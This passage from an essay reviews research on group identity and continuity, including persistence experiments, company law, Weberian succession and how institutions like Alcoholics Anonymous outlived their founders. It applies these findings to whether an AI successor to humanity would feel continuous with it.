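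Most of this research is about how the past connects to the present. In an experiment reported in *The past as a determinant of the present*, Jetten and Wohl (2012) told English participants either that England's present was continuous with its past or that it was not. Among people who identified strongly with England, those who read about a break felt more *collective angst*, which is worry that one's group may not survive or may lose what makes it distinct. They were also more opposed to immigration. People who identified less strongly did not react this way.

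An AI successor lies in the future, so beliefs about what a group will become are more relevant. In *Our ways will not change*, Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) asked Italians how similar Italians would be in 50 years to how they are now. In a survey of 200 people, those who expected more similarity felt less collective angst (a correlation of −0.32). In a later experiment, 252 people watched time-lapse videos of the Italian flag, a square in Rome and the Leaning Tower of Pisa between 2023 and 2073. Nothing changed in one version, while in the other futuristic buildings and vehicles appeared and classical architecture vanished. Participants also listed five ways Italians would stay the same or become different.

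Those who had seen an unchanging Italy felt less collective angst than the others (2.43 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale) and were less anxious about immigrants (2.93 against 3.51). The effect on angst appeared only among people with a strong national identity. Simić and colleagues conclude that confidence in the group's future can make people more open to outsiders, whereas earlier work had mostly linked a strong sense of the past with suspicion of them.

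The evidence for greater openness is weaker than the evidence for reduced worry. The videos had no significant direct effect on prejudice or on willingness to act on behalf of immigrants until the researchers adjusted for political views, which they had not planned to do. The experiment had no neutral group, so the difference could mean that the video of an unchanging Italy reassured people or that the futuristic one alarmed them.

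The altered videos are about as close as this research comes to showing people a world remade by technology. They contained no AI, and Italians still lived in the world they showed, but the loss of familiar landmarks may have been enough to make people worry about Italy's future. An AI government that left flags, squares and old buildings alone might cause less alarm than an equally powerful one that rebuilt everything.

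### When the past is shameful

People do not always want their group to stay the same. In a 2014 online experiment, 316 Germans read an invented newspaper article about political life after West Germany adopted its constitution in 1949. Some read that Germans had grown more and more interested in politics and had helped build a working democracy. Others read that Germans had lost interest and let democracy down. The article then claimed either that today's Germans still thought and behaved the same way or that they had changed fundamentally.

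Participants rated how much the article threatened their identity on a scale from 1 to 7. When the past was good, threat was lower if Germans had stayed the same (2.79) than if they had changed (3.39). When the past was bad, threat was instead higher if Germans had stayed the same (3.45) than if they had changed (3.02). Both differences were larger among people who saw being German as central to who they were.

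The researchers described this as a test of historical continuity, but the article was mostly about whether Germans still thought and behaved as they used to, which is closer to cultural continuity. Readers of the two versions differed by less than half a point in how connected they thought the history was (4.80 against 4.38). The bad past probably felt threatening because it suggested that Germans were still like that, rather than because one event had led to another. The fault described was only political apathy, and a history of atrocities might produce a stronger or different reaction.

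Someone who sees human history mainly as a record of war and cruelty might, by the same reasoning, prefer an AI successor that did not take after us. Such a successor would score low on cultural continuity, at least for the traits that person was ashamed of, and might be more welcome as a result. But the Germans who read that their compatriots had changed fundamentally could put a bad past behind them without having to consider whether they were still Germans. People who hoped that AI would improve on humanity would have to accept that the improved version was not human.

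## Which changes a group can undergo and still be judged the same

Nobody asked the participants in that experiment whether the Germans of 1949 and the Germans of 2014 were the same group. Their answers would have been *persistence judgements*, which are judgements of whether something that has changed is still the same thing. Experiments on persistence judgements are mostly about boats, bands, clubs and schools.

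"The same" has two meanings. A woman who comes home from a war may not be the same as before, but she still owns her house and is still married to her husband. Philosophers say that she has changed qualitatively but kept her numerical identity, meaning that she is still one and the same person. Lasagni's argument about groups concerns numerical identity, and so does the question of whether an AI civilisation would be humanity. A large difference between a successor and its predecessor doesn't settle that question, since an adult is the same person as the newborn they once were despite enormous differences.

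People could use several criteria to judge whether a group is still the same. Suppose a town has had a newspaper since 1900. People might consider it the same newspaper because some of the same people work there (its parts), because its editor, reporters and printers still deal with one another as they always did (its structure), or because it still has whatever makes it work the way it does, such as the family that runs it (its cause). They might also consider it the same because it still informs the town (its purpose) or is still honest and well written (its valued traits). These features tend to go together in ordinary life, so researchers invent stories in which some change and others stay the same.

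*Normative judgments and individual essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example about a single person. Jim, an accountant, had plastic surgery that made him look like Marsha, an actress, and 15% of participants thought his identity had changed. When Jim received Marsha's brain instead, 45% thought so. People evidently gave more weight to what controls Jim's behaviour than to how he looks. In another experiment, people were more likely to conclude that a man was no longer himself when he lost his moral traits than when he lost his preferences or perception.

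### A boat with new planks

The ship of Theseus is an old puzzle about whether a thing's identity depends on its parts or its structure. In Plutarch's version, people replaced the ship's rotting planks one at a time until none of the originals remained. Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the discarded planks. Both ships have a claim to be the original, but they can't both be it.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, gave 2,722 people in 22 locations a version of the story. In it, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks, and last month he assembled them according to the old plans, so he now has two boats. Among the 2,426 participants who understood the story, 64% said the repaired boat was Drifter.

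Answers varied from place to place. In Italy 82% chose the repaired boat, while in Mongolia participants split evenly. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made of old planks. Average certainty was about 79 out of 100 whichever boat people chose. The researchers conclude that people everywhere have two criteria, form and material, but weigh them differently. They also suggest that traditional societies give more weight to material. The evidence for this comes from 56 Nasa participants and 38 Bedouins in Israel, and the Bedouin sample was too small to distinguish their 63% from an even split.

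Participants with the highest score on a test of reflective thinking were more divided than those with the lowest. The highest scorers favoured the repaired boat by 58% to 42%, compared with 76% to 24% among the lowest scorers.

The story is about a rowboat rather than a group, and participants had to choose one of the two boats as Drifter; they couldn't answer both or neither. No one read a version in which John had burned the old planks, which might have made the repaired boat much easier to accept. That version would have been closer to what happens in groups, since departed members seldom reassemble elsewhere under the old name. Still, the result suggests that gradual replacement would not satisfy everyone, because about a third of these participants rejected the repaired boat even though its planks were replaced over decades through maintenance alone.

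### Clubs with the same members

Two groups can also have the same members but different structures, as when the same five people make up a chess club and a nature club. In six studies, Noyes, Keil and colleagues (2023, *Same people, different group*) found that people do not think of an organised group as simply its members. Participants counted groups with identical members as two when the roles and relations within them differed, even if both groups did the same thing, as when the same people play chess together on Monday and again on Tuesday.

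One of the studies compared clubs with tables, and participants also treated tables as different when the same parts were arranged differently. In another, participants rated groups as existing in space and time, much as physical objects do. In the last, participants judged the same person to be an exemplary member of one group and a blameworthy member of another, although the two groups had the same members.

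These findings are evidence that membership alone doesn't determine a group's identity. The chess players example suggests that purpose alone doesn't either, since two groups can share a purpose. But participants counted groups rather than following one group through a change, so the studies are only indirect evidence about persistence. They make it plausible that a country could seem like a different country if the relations between its citizens changed enough, even if the citizens themselves stayed the same.

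Philosophers explain the intuition about clubs in different ways. Richardson (2022) holds that groups are material things, and that the two clubs only seem distinct because people see them as governed by conflicting social norms. If so, a reorganisation that left a group's norms alone might disturb people less than one that changed them. Costigan, in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups*, argues that organised groups are abstract artefacts, because some of them persist without any members. One example might be a committee whose members have all resigned and whose replacements have not yet been appointed. Costigan's view fits the way lawyers talk about companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the responses of participants who located groups in space and time.

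### What a group's rules allow

Groups can survive changes of structure. A family is still the same family after a second child is born, and a police force is still the same force after it takes on a new district. Structuralists, who hold that a group's identity depends on its structure, therefore need a way to tell the changes a group survives from those that end it.

On Lasagni's account, whether a group survives a change depends on what gives the group its structure, such as a charter, a contract or a shared habit. These "grounds" leave some room for the structure to vary. For example, a committee that picks the winner of a competition might switch from majority voting to unanimity. It survives the switch if its charter allows either method or lets the members choose. But if the charter forbids unanimity and members have no power to amend it, the body that decides by unanimity afterwards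 is a different committee. Italy cut its parliament from 945 members to 600 in a way that its constitution permits, so on this account the parliament is the same one.

Some changes are unforeseen, as when a committee elects a spokesperson although its charter doesn't mention one. Lasagni thinks the committee persists as long as none of its grounds rules the change out. Lasagni also assumes that only individuals or groups can fill a group's positions, so an AI system could take a seat only if it counted as an individual or a group.

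Lasagni concedes that a group's grounds can be hard to identify. Some are written down, but others are unstated beliefs and habits, and a band's structure may depend partly on how its fans feel about it. This matters for a group's public standing because its members could follow every written rule and still break an unwritten one that outsiders had taken for granted. The account is also a philosopher's proposal about when groups really persist. Ordinary people seldom read charters, and experiments suggest that they consider something else when judging whether a group is still the same.

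### Changes for the better and for the worse

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that people's values affect which changes they think a thing can survive. In their first study, 234 people recruited online read about a band, a physics paper, a nation, a university or a medical conference. In one version of the story about the nation, Bellshore, local governments in most regions taught people to express their opinions freely, while those in a few regions taught them to discriminate against anyone who was different. Some regions then changed their policies, so that most taught discrimination. The other version reversed this change, so the amount of change was the same in both.

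Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Bellshore was "not really the same country" afterwards. They also said whether they sided with someone who thought the original Bellshore no longer existed or with someone who disagreed. The researchers averaged the two answers. Agreement that the subject of the story had changed identity was 5.67 when it had got worse and 4.99 when it had improved, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Agreement was higher after a change for the worse in all five stories, including Bellshore's, where nobody had left or arrived.

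Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so even people who read about an improvement leaned towards saying that the thing was no longer the same, though less strongly than people who read about a decline. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the scale measures how far people agree, so a rating of 4 might come from someone who is sure that a thing either persists or doesn't but can't tell which, rather than from someone who thinks it half survives. The study had no story about a neutral change, so the gap between the averages could mean that improvement protects a thing's identity, that decline damages it, or both.

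People disagree about which changes are improvements, and the second study made use of this disagreement. In it, 244 people read about a scout club that either made Christian lessons compulsory on almost all its trips or dropped them from almost all, and about a conference that came to focus on either climate change or military technology. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that identity was lost when the change was in a liberal direction (a correlation of 0.25), and liberals were more likely to say so when it was in a conservative direction (0.24). Correlations of this size account for about 6% of the variation in answers. The results were less certain for each story separately, and only liberals' reaction to the more Christian scout club was clearly significant. Still, people judged the same stories differently according to their politics, so a dispute about whether a changed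 institution is "still us" may be partly a dispute about whether the change was a good one.

The third study, with 216 people, ruled out the explanation that people simply think a bad nation hardly deserves to be called a nation. After Bellshore or one of the other things had got worse, participants still agreed strongly that it belonged to its category (6.34 out of 7). But they denied that it reflected "the true essence" of the original more strongly after a decline (5.36) than after an improvement (3.73), and these answers statistically explained the effect on identity. However, asking whether something has kept its true essence comes close to asking whether it is still the same thing, so it is not very surprising that the two answers went together.

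The fourth study is more informative because it varied what participants were told the school's essence was. The 640 participants read about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional school in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that the school was really about the academic subjects and that the ideology was a thin veneer. The other half read the opposite. In the story, a new rector then abolished one type of course. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that the school was no longer the same.

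| What the school was really about | New rector keeps only Nazi ideology | New rector keeps only academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

Turning the school into a Nazi school disrupted its identity more than reforming it did when the school was good at heart, but less when it was Nazi at heart. This reversal is hard to explain if people call a thing "different" just to express disapproval, since they surely disapproved of the Nazi school in both cases. Averaged across both cases, getting worse and getting better were about equally disruptive (5.02 and 4.96). What people think a group is at heart seems to matter most, and goodness matters because people assume a good heart unless told otherwise.

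The reversal may have occurred because losing a veneer is a smaller change than losing everything underneath it, and the experiment can't exclude this explanation. A pilot study also produced a reversal, but it was weaker and not significant, which De Freitas and colleagues attributed to people's habit of assuming the best. Diamantis also reports that a neutral change to the school, such as a turnover in its administration, did not have the same effect, but the original study did not test a neutral change, and every version had a new rector.

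People might assume that other humans are good at heart because it helps them cooperate, but that wouldn't explain why they assume the same of a conference or a physics paper. The effect was also no stronger for the things that people rated as more like a person, although with only five things to compare, this is weak evidence. The researchers suggest that people may see the purpose of a band as making meaningful music, and the purpose of a physics paper as making a valuable contribution. Something that got worse would then be failing at its purpose.

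### Whether purpose explains the effect

Rose, Schaffer and Tobia followed up this suggestion in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*. Kevin Tobia worked on both papers. "Teleology" means explaining things by what they are for, which people do surprisingly widely. Even college-educated adults agree with the statement that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. In an earlier experiment by David Rose, people read about a rock that provided minerals for micro-organisms. Whether they thought the rock still existed depended on whether it kept feeding the micro-organisms. Whether it had been dented or ground to powder made no detectable difference.

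Value and purpose usually change together, so the researchers needed stories that separated them. The Iserlohn Institute could give up teaching and become an aid organisation that helped Jews escape the genocide, which would make it morally better but no longer a school. Or it could remain a school but teach only Nazi ideology. The aid organisation should seem more like the same institute if people care about valued traits, and the Nazi school should if they care about purpose.

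Four studies used this design, each with between 168 and 203 people after exclusions. Besides the institute, they covered a band, a physics paper and a hedge trimmer that someone rebuilt with better parts, rebuilt with worse parts or made part of a sculpture. Higher numbers here mean that people thought the original still existed, the reverse of the scale De Freitas and colleagues used.

| | Purpose kept | Purpose lost | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
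|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 3.79 | 2.62 | 4.11 | 2.39 |
| Band | 4.05 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 3.69 |
| Physics paper | 3.64 | 2.20 | 3.62 | 2.37 |
| Hedge trimmer | 4.68 | 3.45 | 3.95 | 4.09 |

People were less likely to judge each of the four things to be the same if it had lost its purpose. Whether the change was for the better also mattered for the institute and the paper, which the stories described as good at heart. For the institute, it mattered even more than losing the purpose of teaching. It made no significant difference for the band, described as superficial and commercial at heart, or for the trimmer, described as low-quality at heart.

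Rose and colleagues nevertheless argue that purpose alone explains these judgements. They also asked participants whether the change fitted the thing's "true purpose", and used an algorithm to search for the causal model that best fitted the answers. In all four studies, the rating of true purpose was the only direct cause of the persistence judgement in that model. Moral evaluation either affected the judgement through purpose or wasn't a cause.

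One problem is that participants' idea of a true purpose already included values. A school that teaches only Nazi ideology is still teaching, and the design counted it as having kept its purpose. Yet participants rated the institute's fit with its true purpose at 1.96 out of 7 when it changed for the worse, compared with 4.52 when it changed for the better. The researchers consider whether people heard the word "true" as praise, but argue that the wording alone can't be responsible because improving or spoiling the hedge trimmer did not affect its purpose rating. That result may not carry over to schools, since a hedge trimmer's purpose is much plainer. In the band study, moral evaluation also still predicted persistence judgements after the researchers controlled for purpose, and the algorithm treated it as a consequence of those judgements.

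Experiments in an earlier draft of *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, left out of the published version, provide stronger support. Half the participants read about something good at heart and half about something bad at heart, so a change for the worse no longer always meant losing the core. Losing its purpose had a large effect on whether participants judged that the institute, band or paper survived (partial eta squared between 0.14 and 0.22). Getting better or worse had a small effect for the institute and the band (about 0.03) and no detectable effect for the paper. Purpose therefore seems to matter more than value when the experiment separates the two.

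A group's purpose is less clear. Rose and colleagues use a band that starts playing covers at drug dealers' parties as an example of a group that gets worse but stays true to its mission. In their experiment, however, they class nearly the same change as a loss of purpose. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the band still plays music but no longer makes its own. The more broadly a group's purpose is described, the more changes the group can survive. Humanity has no agreed purpose, broad or narrow, so even people who cared only about purpose could disagree about whether a successor was serving it.

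### Companies in law and in the public mind

Companies replace all their parts, merge with one another and split in two, changes that would be bizarre in a person. Legal rules determine which company is responsible for an old crime, and Diamantis compares those rules with what the experiments suggest about ordinary people's judgments.

The law and ordinary people differ even about what a company is at a single moment. American criminal law attributes to a company whatever an employee does within the scope of the job and with some intent to benefit the company. One speeding delivery driver is enough to make the company guilty, but the law does not combine the conduct of several employees. Diamantis cites an English case in which a ferry capsized and nearly 200 passengers died. The court found that the crew as a whole had been grossly negligent but that no single member had been, and it dismissed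 the manslaughter charge against the company. Ordinary people tend to see a company as one agent that acts through many employees, so they would probably have found the company guilty.

When a company divides, the law can also treat both resulting companies as continuations of the original. If a firm turns one of its divisions into a separate company, prosecutors may be able to pursue either company for a crime committed before the split. If two firms merge, the combined firm is responsible for the crimes of both. After a split, Diamantis expects the public to identify the old firm with one or both of the resulting companies, depending on which inherited its defining traits, such as a strong culture of honesty or a habit of cutting corners.

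This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used schools and bands, and people may be less charitable to companies. Diamantis notes that the public regards business with moral suspicion, so people may not assume that a company is good at heart. If they don't, the Iserlohn results suggest that a disgraced company that truly reformed might strike them as a new company, which would benefit its managers but not help them in court.

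Neither the law nor the experiments were designed with software in mind. The law treats a company's computer systems as property, like its buildings, and treats only human beings as able to act for it. Taken literally, the rule about employees would mean that a company run entirely by software could not commit a crime, even though it would still be the same company in law.

In studies of groups, researchers usually tell participants who the members are, so the studies reveal little about how people decide who or what belongs. To find out whether people count software as part of a company, Diamantis proposes asking them whether and when a company is responsible for harm that its algorithms cause. The answers would be useful but hard to interpret, because a company is also responsible when its boiler explodes, and nobody thinks of the boiler as a member of the company. Someone who accepted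 software as one part of a company might also still think that the company had ceased to exist once only software remained.

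## How institutions outlive their founders

Most of the schools, bands and clubs in the experiments on persistence were fictional. Real institutions go through the same kinds of changes, and losing a founder is one of the hardest, because followers often obey a founder for reasons that don't apply to anyone else.

### How a founder's authority passes to others

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote the classic account of this problem in the early twentieth century. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he distinguishes three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate. Under legal authority, people obey rules, and they obey officials only because the rules put those officials in office. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position that custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they believe that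 person has exceptional gifts, and the belief need not be true. Weber includes Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as an example of charismatic authority, though he allows that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler.

Charismatic authority ends when the leader dies or the followers stop believing, unless it is converted into something more durable, a process Weber calls *routinisation*. Followers want their community to continue, and the leader's staff want this even more, because they want a regular income, a family life and a secure social position. If AI systems replaced all of an institution's staff, it would lose the people who, on Weber's account, have the strongest interest in keeping it going.

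Weber lists six ways to settle who comes next.

| Route | One of Weber's examples | What makes the new leader legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a person with the right signs | The Dalai Lama | Having the signs |
| Oracles, lots or divine judgement | Saul, the biblical king | The method of selection |
| Choice by the leader | Roman dictators | The act of choosing |
| Choice by the leader's staff | Bishops and popes | A correct procedure |
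| Heredity | Hereditary monarchs | Descent |
| Ritual | Anointed priests | The ritual |

Each route makes legitimacy depend less on the leader's own gifts. People obey a hereditary king because of whose son he is, even if he has no charisma. When a leader or the leader's staff choose a successor, the community still has to recognise the choice. If a company's directors appointed an AI system as chief executive, the appointment would still need that recognition.

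An AI could not succeed a leader by descent, but succession by ritual looks more promising because it attaches the leader's powers to an office. An ordained priest keeps the powers of the priesthood whatever his personal qualities. Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, argues that it is too simple to treat Weber's charisma as purely personal, as modern readers often do. However, Christians fought over the idea of a charismatic office for centuries. Quakers dismissed preachers whose authority came from their office as "hirelings". People who accept that an office carries authority can still insist on deciding who is fit to hold it.

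### Survival, change and felt continuity

Suppose the founder of a charity that runs soup kitchens dies. The charity may soon close. It may survive for decades by renting its kitchens to restaurants, until its old volunteers no longer recognise it. Or it may keep serving the same soup but seem like a different charity to the volunteers, because they had valued it for its founder.

Survival, resistance to change and felt continuity (people's sense that the group is still the same one) are different outcomes. Felt continuity matters most for AI successors. But the largest studies of founders measure the other two, because public records show when an organisation closed or moved and seldom show what people thought about it.

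### When founders left their magazines

In *Survival beyond succession*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) followed 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 closed during that period. They counted a magazine as closed only if it stopped for good, not if it was temporarily suspended or merged. They recorded 256 departures of founding editors, who chose and often wrote the contents, and 241 of founding publishers, who managed the money and the printing.

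The researchers then estimated how a founder's departure affected the risk of closing, allowing for the magazine's age, location and other circumstances. The coefficient for losing a founding editor was 0.553, which translates into a ratio of risks:

risk after the founding editor leaves ÷ risk otherwise = e^0.553 ≈ 1.74

A magazine with a 10% chance of closing within a year would have had a roughly 17% chance after losing its founding editor. After losing its founding publisher, the chance would have been roughly 14%, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Haveman and Khaire conclude that editors mattered more, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

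Haveman and Khaire also expected strongly ideological magazines to suffer most from losing a founding editor, because a successor seldom shares a zealous founder's commitment. To measure ideology, they counted words related to belief and zeal in the prospectuses of 120 magazines. Religious and social reform magazines used many such words, while literary, medical and scientific ones used few. They report that losing a founding editor did more harm to the ideological magazines. They found weak evidence that ties to a church, college or learned society reduced the harm to these magazines, perhaps because a sponsor could help find an equally committed editor.

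The paper describes its ideology scale inconsistently, which makes the ideology result less certain. The results table labels 1 as high ideology and 3 as low, which would reverse the finding. The label is probably wrong. Given the number of magazines of each type, the average score across magazines would be about 1.8 if 3 meant high and 2.2 if 3 meant low. Magazines with higher scores lasted longer and so contributed more yearly records, which should make the average across records higher than the average across magazines. The average across records was 2.06, which is above 1.8 but below 2.2, so it fits only if 3 meant high.

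Groups that exist to promote a belief may be especially vulnerable when they lose their founders. If an AI system took over a church or a campaign, members would want to know whether it believed in the cause, just as they would with a new editor of an abolitionist magazine.

The study is less informative about cause and effect. Some editors may have left because their magazines were already failing, and the analysis does not separate them from those who left for other reasons.

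### When founders died

A founder's early death rarely has to do with how the business is doing, so it offers a better test. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, compared American start-ups that lost a founder this way with similar ones that did not. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* gives the sample as 33,000 start-ups, with census data from 1990 to 2015. The study counted a start-up as changed if it moved to a new location or industry.

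Kim and Kim found that start-ups became less likely to change after a founder's death, especially during a recession, although many investors expect a company to become more flexible once its founder has gone. The size of the effect is less clear. Rice Business reports a fall of about 24% in the likelihood of change, while Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed one of the researchers, reports about 50%.

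The researchers attribute the effect to founders having the authority and vision to push through big changes. But some founders use that authority to prevent change. Tim Westergren, a co-founder of the music service Pandora, held on to curated radio while Spotify let listeners choose any song. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker when the founder who died had more experience in the company's industry.

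After its founder dies, a start-up may stay in the same business out of loyalty, or because nobody left has the power to change it. An AI successor with full authority over a company would have that power, so it might change the company far more than bereaved employees would. That would give people more reason to think the old company was gone.

NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021) summarises a study which found that the premature death of a founder, or of an employee who had joined in the first year, had a large and lasting negative effect on a start-up's survival, growth and productivity. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* reports that a founder's death increased the risk of closure more than the death of such an employee, although both reduced the firm's size by similar amounts.

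Sudden death is an unusually bad way to lose a leader, and planned replacements can turn out better. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx studied start-ups whose investors replaced the founder. These start-ups did worse than those that kept their founders, but struggling companies may be more likely to replace them. To account for this, they used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affected how many outside executives were available for reasons unrelated to any one company. Using this method, they found that replacing the founder improved performance.

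None of these studies asked employees whether their company still felt like the same one, so the nearest evidence is whether they stayed. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) reports that more employees left after a founder's departure, relying especially on cases where the founder died prematurely. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked with the founder longest, and in older and larger start-ups, even though these might seem to need their founders less. The paper suggests that employees gradually adapt to a founder's skills, relationships and culture. But employees also leave when a company's prospects get worse, so the departures are only indirect evidence that the company no longer felt like the same one.

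### Alcoholics Anonymous

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship whose members help one another stay sober, prepared to continue without its founders while one of them could still take part. Bill W. and Dr. Bob started it in 1935. AA Grapevine's *What Is The Third Legacy* (1955) explains that from 1951, delegates met with AA's trustees in New York every year as an experiment, in an assembly called the General Service Conference. In 1954 the Conference renamed the foundation that had looked after AA's affairs. *4th General Service Conf of AA* (1954) describes the foundation as now "simply the custodial arm" of the Conference.

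The formal transfer took place in St. Louis on 3 July 1955, at AA's twentieth-anniversary convention. Dr. Bob had died in 1950. Bill W. asked several thousand members and their families to approve a resolution, and they answered with a loud "aye". The Conference's delegates had already adopted it unanimously, according to *The Conference Then and Now* (1955).

*AA's Co-founder Asks Fellowship to "Take Over"* (1955) gives the full text of the resolution that made the Conference the sole successor to both founders and the guardian of the Twelve Traditions, the principles by which AA groups run themselves. In Weber's terms, a leader chose the successor and the followers recognised the choice, but the successor was an assembly with written rules instead of another charismatic person. The reason stated in the resolution was to prevent future struggles for prestige and personal power.

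The Conference inherited the founders' duties but received only limited powers. It may not punish anyone or make rules that bind any AA group or member. It also can't rewrite AA's principles by itself. To change the Traditions, it must notify the registered groups around the world, give them at least six months to consider the proposal, and obtain written consent from three-quarters of those that reply. Groups that don't reply aren't counted, so if there were 100,000 groups and only 8,000 replied, 6,000 could approve a change. Alcoholics Anonymous (2024) still prints a statement that the Conference comes close to being AA's voice but "cannot be an A.A. authority".

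Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has outlived its founder. It had nearly two million members and more than 106,000 local groups in 2007, according to *Twelve Defining Moments in AA History* (2008). In *Organizational Ghosts*, Bednar and Brown cite research by Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer, who found that the founder's death hardly affected AA's activities because its structure and procedures already embodied his values.

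But AA did not stay the same. Awbrey (2008), in *Becoming Bureaucratic*, concludes that internal problems, disputes over legitimacy and an uncertain environment turned both AA and Narcotics Anonymous into bureaucracies that resemble the organisations around them. Weber would have expected this. There is less evidence about how members felt. *What We Were Like* (1989) quotes a member who wrote at the time that the highlight of St. Louis was when Bill "asked us to take up responsibility for our very life". That member evidently saw the handover as the fellowship coming of age, but one contributor to AA's own magazine may not be typical of its members.

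An institution could give an AI successor terms similar to those Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) gave its delegates, with a trial of several years, narrow powers and a vote of the members before any change to the institution's principles. However, AA's founders handed their authority to other members, so nobody had to decide whether the delegates belonged to the fellowship. With an AI system, people would ask first whether it belonged.

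### Friends of the Earth

AA's members had a written statement of their principles when the founders handed over. Other groups discover only when a founder leaves that they disagree about what they stand for. *Leadership succession and the emergence of an organizational identity threat* (Balser and Carmin, 2009) examines the succession at Friends of the Earth, an environmental organisation that David Brower founded in 1969. When Brower stepped down and a new leadership proposed changes, employees judged the changes by their differing ideas of what the organisation was. The succession exposed these differences and led to internal conflict.

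The disagreement predated Brower's departure, and Balser and Carmin describe it as latent. While a founder is in charge, people with incompatible ideas of what a group is can all point to the founder as proof that they are right. A successor has to make choices, and each choice shows some of them that they were wrong. Similarly, when researchers in the Iserlohn experiments told participants different things about what a school was at heart, the participants disagreed about whether it had survived.

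Friends of the Earth is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens. But it gives reason to doubt that a new leader can keep everyone's loyalty just by promising to preserve the group's identity, because employees may disagree about what that identity is. People disagree at least as much about what is essential to humanity. Some might see an AI successor designed to preserve human creativity as a faithful heir, while others, such as those who think family or faith matters most, might see it as an impostor.

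### Leaders who stay in people's minds

A leader can also influence a group for years after leaving it. Bednar and Brown studied two organisations that were merging and found that employees still looked to two former chief executives for guidance. Employees had come to think of them as the organisation's creators, though neither had founded it. Each had become the group prototype, the members' picture of an ideal member. Bednar and Brown call such people "organisational ghosts".

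To become a ghost, a leader first had to be widely known, admired and adored. The leader's influence then lasted because employees associated the leader with the organisation's values, carried on the leader's practices and preserved physical reminders. Apple, for example, has left Steve Jobs's office untouched since his death. His successor, Tim Cook, has said, "I literally think about him every day."

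Employees met these ghosts in what Bednar and Brown call "ghostly encounters". Some were memories of real experiences, and others were imagined, as when someone wonders what a former boss would have said about a decision. These encounters comforted people and helped to protect the organisation. They also made other values seem inferior, which could be awkward in a merger, when two groups had to coexist.

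The memory of a founder can divide people too. *Of 'spectres' and 'ghosts'* (Galois-Faurie, Barros and Grima, 2022) draws on interviews with 38 people connected with a Swiss training company founded in 1971. Its founder had insisted on excellence and rigid working methods. After he sold the company and left, it became more caring and flexible, and his memory eased the transition by serving as a loose reference point. Employees later bought the company, and a new strategy revived the identity its founder had given it. This split people's loyalties, because many had become attached to the newer identity. The company's marketing director organised the interviews, so the most disaffected employees may not have taken part.

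These cases suggest that a group can feel continuous even when nobody like its old leader is in charge, as long as its members still imagine what that leader would say. An AI civilisation might treat humans similarly, keeping their records and asking what they would have wanted, and people today might find that reassuring. But in the merged organisation and the training company, the people who remembered the leader were other members of the group. If AIs replaced humans, no human would be left to remember anyone.

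The Swiss company also shows that being faithful to the past can come too late. AI systems learn from what people have already written, so a successor could defend values that living people have since abandoned.

### What the survivors share and which cases are missing

AA, Apple and the merged organisation all preserved their leaders' values through things that could outlast the leaders, such as written rules, habits or a successor the leader had prepared. AA and Apple also passed authority to insiders. These cases suggest, but do not prove, that these practices keep an institution going after its founder leaves.

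Trice and Beyer's research provides some support because it compares AA with the National Council on Alcoholism, which dealt with the same problem but whose succession went badly. Bednar and Brown report that the new leader "diluted and confused" the founder's influence, and that the council fell into conflict and broke into factions. This comparison is more informative than AA's success alone, though a fellowship of local groups and a national council differ in many ways besides how they handled succession.

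Most famous cases have no such comparison, so conclusions drawn from them are prone to *survivorship bias*, the error of considering only the cases that lasted. Suppose 1,000 movements lose their founders, and 800 of them had written down their rules. If 5% of each type survive, the survivors are 40 movements with written rules and 10 without. A historian who studied only the survivors would find that 80% had written rules and might credit the rules with saving them, even though movements without written rules survived at the same rate.

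Weber's examples carry this risk, since the papacy and the caste system are well known partly because they lasted so long. Weber recognised that some groups never solve the problem of succession, but did not estimate how many. Bednar and Brown's study has a similar limit, since they examined two leaders whom employees remembered vividly. Former leaders who have since been forgotten might have been equally admired while in charge.

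Even Haveman and Khaire, who counted failures, could not find them all. Their data cover about 40% of the magazines that existed in the period, and the missing ones are most likely to be small and short-lived. The true effect of losing an editor was larger than the estimate if many of the missing magazines closed soon after their founding editors left, and smaller if most closed with their founders still in charge. Census records are much more complete because they include start-ups that nobody would otherwise remember, but they don't show what people thought.

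A similar bias can arise within a group that survives. People who think the group has lost its identity tend to leave, and those who remain later describe it as the same group. Most first-hand accounts of AA's handover come from AA's own publications, which are unlikely to feature members who drifted away. In start-ups, the people who had worked with the founder longest were especially likely to leave after the founder's departure, and they were also best placed to notice what had changed. A survey of the staff ten years later could find a strong sense of continuity partly because the doubters had left. People could leave a charity run by AI in the same way, but if AI ran all of civilisation, those who rejected it would have nowhere to go.

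## When the heir is an outsider or the claim is disputed

The delegates who took over Alcoholics Anonymous were already members, and nobody else claimed to be the founders' heir. An AI successor might be an outsider and face rival claims. Business families in Japan, the Manchu emperors of China and the early Mormons all faced doubts about an heir, either because the heir was an outsider or because several people claimed the position.

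### Adopted heirs in Japanese family firms

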